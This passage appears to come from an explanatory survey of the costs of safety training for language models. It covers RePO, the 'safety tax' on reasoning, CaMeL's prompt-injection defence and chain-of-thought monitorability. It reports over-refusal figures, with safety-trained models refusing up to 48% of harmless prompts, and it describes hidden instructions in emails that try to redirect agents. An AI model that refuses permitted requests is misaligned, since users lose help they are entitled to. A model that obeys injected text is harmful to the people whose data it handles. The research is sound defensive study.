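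The average also depends on the mix of prompts. If 80% of prompts were of the second kind, the same model would average 2 and break the limit. A developer who tests mostly with ordinary questions could therefore approve a model that is unsafe for users who mostly ask dangerous ones.

Peng and colleagues replace C with max(C, 0), so that safe responses can't offset unsafe ones. They compared their method, RePO, with Safe RLHF on two models, using the cost model from training as the judge:

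| Model and method | Average cost | Safe responses | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | +0.16 |

Both Safe RLHF models averaged far below the limit of zero, yet 9% and 23% of their responses were unsafe. RePO was safer and also more helpful. Since RePO's limit is stricter, the Safe RLHF models must have been less helpful than their own limit allowed. GPT-4, which judged a largely different set of prompts, rated a much smaller share of responses as safe for both methods. For Alpaca, the share was 51% with Safe RLHF and 72% with RePO.

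Other successors change the limit in different ways:

- *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and aims to supply one. The guarantee still concerns an average.
- *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. In its basic form, the share of responses above any given cost may not exceed the reference model's share. This protects against rare, severe harm only as well as the reference model does. In its tests, the method was more harmless than Safe RLHF and about as helpful.
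- *Safety as a Budget* (2026), which concerns models that also take images, sets one limit on harmful help and another on refusals of harmless requests. Each limit has its own multiplier.

The separate limits in *Safety as a Budget* solve part of the compensation problem. Harmful help is scored as a probability, so the score can't be negative, and the average covers only harmful prompts. If the average is at or below 5%, at most a tenth of responses to those prompts can score 50% or more. A second limit is useful because a model can satisfy the first by refusing everything.

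### The safety tax on reasoning

Safety training may also damage abilities unrelated to harmful requests. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. They trained three such models, all built from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, on 1,000 safety examples each.

They used two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs harmful questions with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. SafeChain contains long chains of thought. The harmful score is the share of 1,000 harmful test questions that drew a harmful answer, according to a moderation model. For s1.1-32B, accuracy is the average over three tests of mathematics and science:

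| Stage | Accuracy | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it reduced accuracy by more than reasoning training had raised it. SafeChain halved the harmful score and reduced accuracy by 7 points.

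For the other two models, Huang and colleagues report accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science:

| Model | Measure | No safety training | SafeChain | DirectRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek32B | Accuracy | 55.6% | 54.6% | 40.4% |
| DeepSeek32B | Harmful score | 50.7% | 42.1% | 6.3% |
| LIMO32B | Accuracy | 49.5% | 41.4% | 34.9% |
| LIMO32B | Harmful score | 29.5% | 30.5% | 1.2% |

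Training LIMO32B on SafeChain made it less accurate but no safer, so the original model Pareto-dominates the trained one.

In the study by Huang and colleagues, all of the safety training was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, and it came after reasoning training had finished. It had no reward for correct reasoning, no cost limit and no multiplier, so nothing in it discouraged the model from getting worse at mathematics. Huang and colleagues describe the trade-off as seemingly unavoidable in this kind of training, but their results do not measure how much capability is lost when a constraint is added to reinforcement learning. The study also simplifies how developers work. As Huang and colleagues note, the makers of DeepSeek-R1 used a second stage of reinforcement learning that aimed to improve harmlessness and reasoning together.

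### Smaller losses at the same level of safety

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that models lost capability because safety training made them imitate text unlike their own. Their method, DGR, has the model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them. If a rewrite is too long or comments on the task instead of doing it, DGR keeps the original.

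They tested DGR on s1.1-7B with three safety datasets. The next table gives average accuracy on four reasoning tests, the average share of safe responses on three safety tests, and the harmful score on a fourth:

| Training data | Accuracy | Safe responses | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 38.3% | 55.1% |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 48.7% | 96.3% | 1.9% |
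| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 98.4% | 17.1% |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 44.1% | 98.1% | 4.8% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 98.4% | 40.0% |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 42.3% | 98.4% | 39.9% |

The original and rewritten versions of R1-ACT matched on each of the three safety tests and had almost the same harmful score, but accuracy was twice as high with the rewritten data. So at least 21 of the 37 points lost with the original data could have been avoided at about the same level of safety.

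The largest gain in accuracy, 30 points on DirectRefusal, may have come partly from a slight loss of safety. With the rewritten version, the share of unsafe responses rose from 1.2% to 8.8% on WildJailbreak, a set of prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

No version regained the original accuracy of 57.8%, though a better method might. Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests effectively, and that accuracy fell as they added more of the original data. Much of the usual safety training may therefore lower accuracy without being needed.

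In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a short stage of supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. A grading model rewarded responses to harmful prompts for assessing the danger, avoiding harmful content, matching the answer to the reasoning and offering useful alternatives. The training data also included mathematics, coding and general questions.

When an update for safety would make reasoning worse, the algorithm removes the conflicting part. If g_r is the update direction for reasoning and g_s the one for safety, it replaces g_s with

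g_s − min(0, g_s · g_r)/‖g_r‖² · g_r.

For example, if g_r = (1, 0) and g_s = (−1, 2), the corrected safety update is (0, 2). This update still improves safety but no longer lowers reasoning performance. The guarantee is exact only for infinitely small steps.

The table compares SAVeR² with other methods on two sizes of DeepSeek's distilled models. Safety is an average of eight scores, and capability is an average over five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge. PPO here receives a single reward for safe responses.

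| Method | 7B: safety | 7B: capability | 14B: safety | 14B: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 44.0 | 65.5 | 60.8 | 73.4 |
| STAR-1, supervised | 82.8 | 61.5 | 87.2 | 68.7 |
| PPO | 83.5 | 62.1 | 75.9 | 72.2 |
| SAVeR² | 92.8 | 64.8 | 94.3 | 73.8 |

(The paper prints 65.8 for the safety of the original 14B model, but its eight scores average 60.8.)

SAVeR² was safer than the alternatives, so this comparison is not at equal safety. It was also more capable than the other safety-trained models, which means those models lost capability unnecessarily. Part of its safety lead comes from scores for the reasoning itself, which SAVeR² trains for directly. On WildJailbreak, SAVeR² and PPO both scored 98.4 at the 7B size, and SAVeR² scored 2.7 points higher on capability.

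The 7B model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. Its average score fell only slightly because gains on other tests offset most of this loss.

The more serious loss is in requests that the model should have answered. Sun and colleagues measured how often models refused harmless prompts, many of which look superficially dangerous:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Average on two safety tests |
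|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 4.7% | 51.7 |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3 |
| SAVeR², no harmless prompts in training | 47.7% | 99.0 |
| SAVeR², with harmless prompts in training | 22.3% | 96.1 |

The safety scores in the main 7B comparison match those of the version that refused 47.7% of harmless prompts, so the nearly unchanged capability score seems to come from that version too. Training on harmless prompts roughly halved these refusals, but the model still refused nearly five times as many harmless prompts as the original model did.

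In principle, safety needn't make a model worse at mathematics, because a policy can respond differently to each prompt. It can refuse to explain a poison and still solve an equation as well as before. Any loss on the equation arises because both behaviours share one network's parameters, and better training can reduce it. But helpfulness has to fall on harmful requests, and also on ambiguous ones, when a student and a poisoner might type the same question. The evidence fits this distinction, since later methods recovered much of the lost reasoning accuracy, but the models still refused many harmless requests.

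### Rules that check an agent's actions

A language model that sends emails or moves money can do harm through its actions as well as its words. Fixed rules can check each tool call before it runs. These rules resemble a safety shield, but they usually lack a model of what might happen several steps later.

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) measured how much capability is lost with one such system, CaMeL, which protects an agent from instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email or other untrusted text. CaMeL turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads any untrusted text, and tracks where each piece of data came from. Security policies then determine whether a tool call may use that data. For example, a policy could stop the agent from sending a private document to an address found in a stranger's message.

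On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, while an undefended agent completed 84%. This 7-point loss reflects CaMeL's entire design, and its security rules may account for only part of it. An agent that has to plan before it reads its data may fail even when no rule blocks it.

### Paying for readable reasoning

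Developers may also give up some performance to keep a model's chain of thought readable. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1 tended to mix languages in its reasoning, so its developers added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance. The reward concerns only the choice of language, so it doesn't ensure that the reasoning explains how the model reached its answer.

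Making a model safer can also require more computation. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested how well a second model could detect properties of a model's behaviour from its reasoning. They found that longer reasoning generally made this easier, and that a developer could get similar capability and easier monitoring by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. However, the smaller model needs more computation in total to produce its answers.
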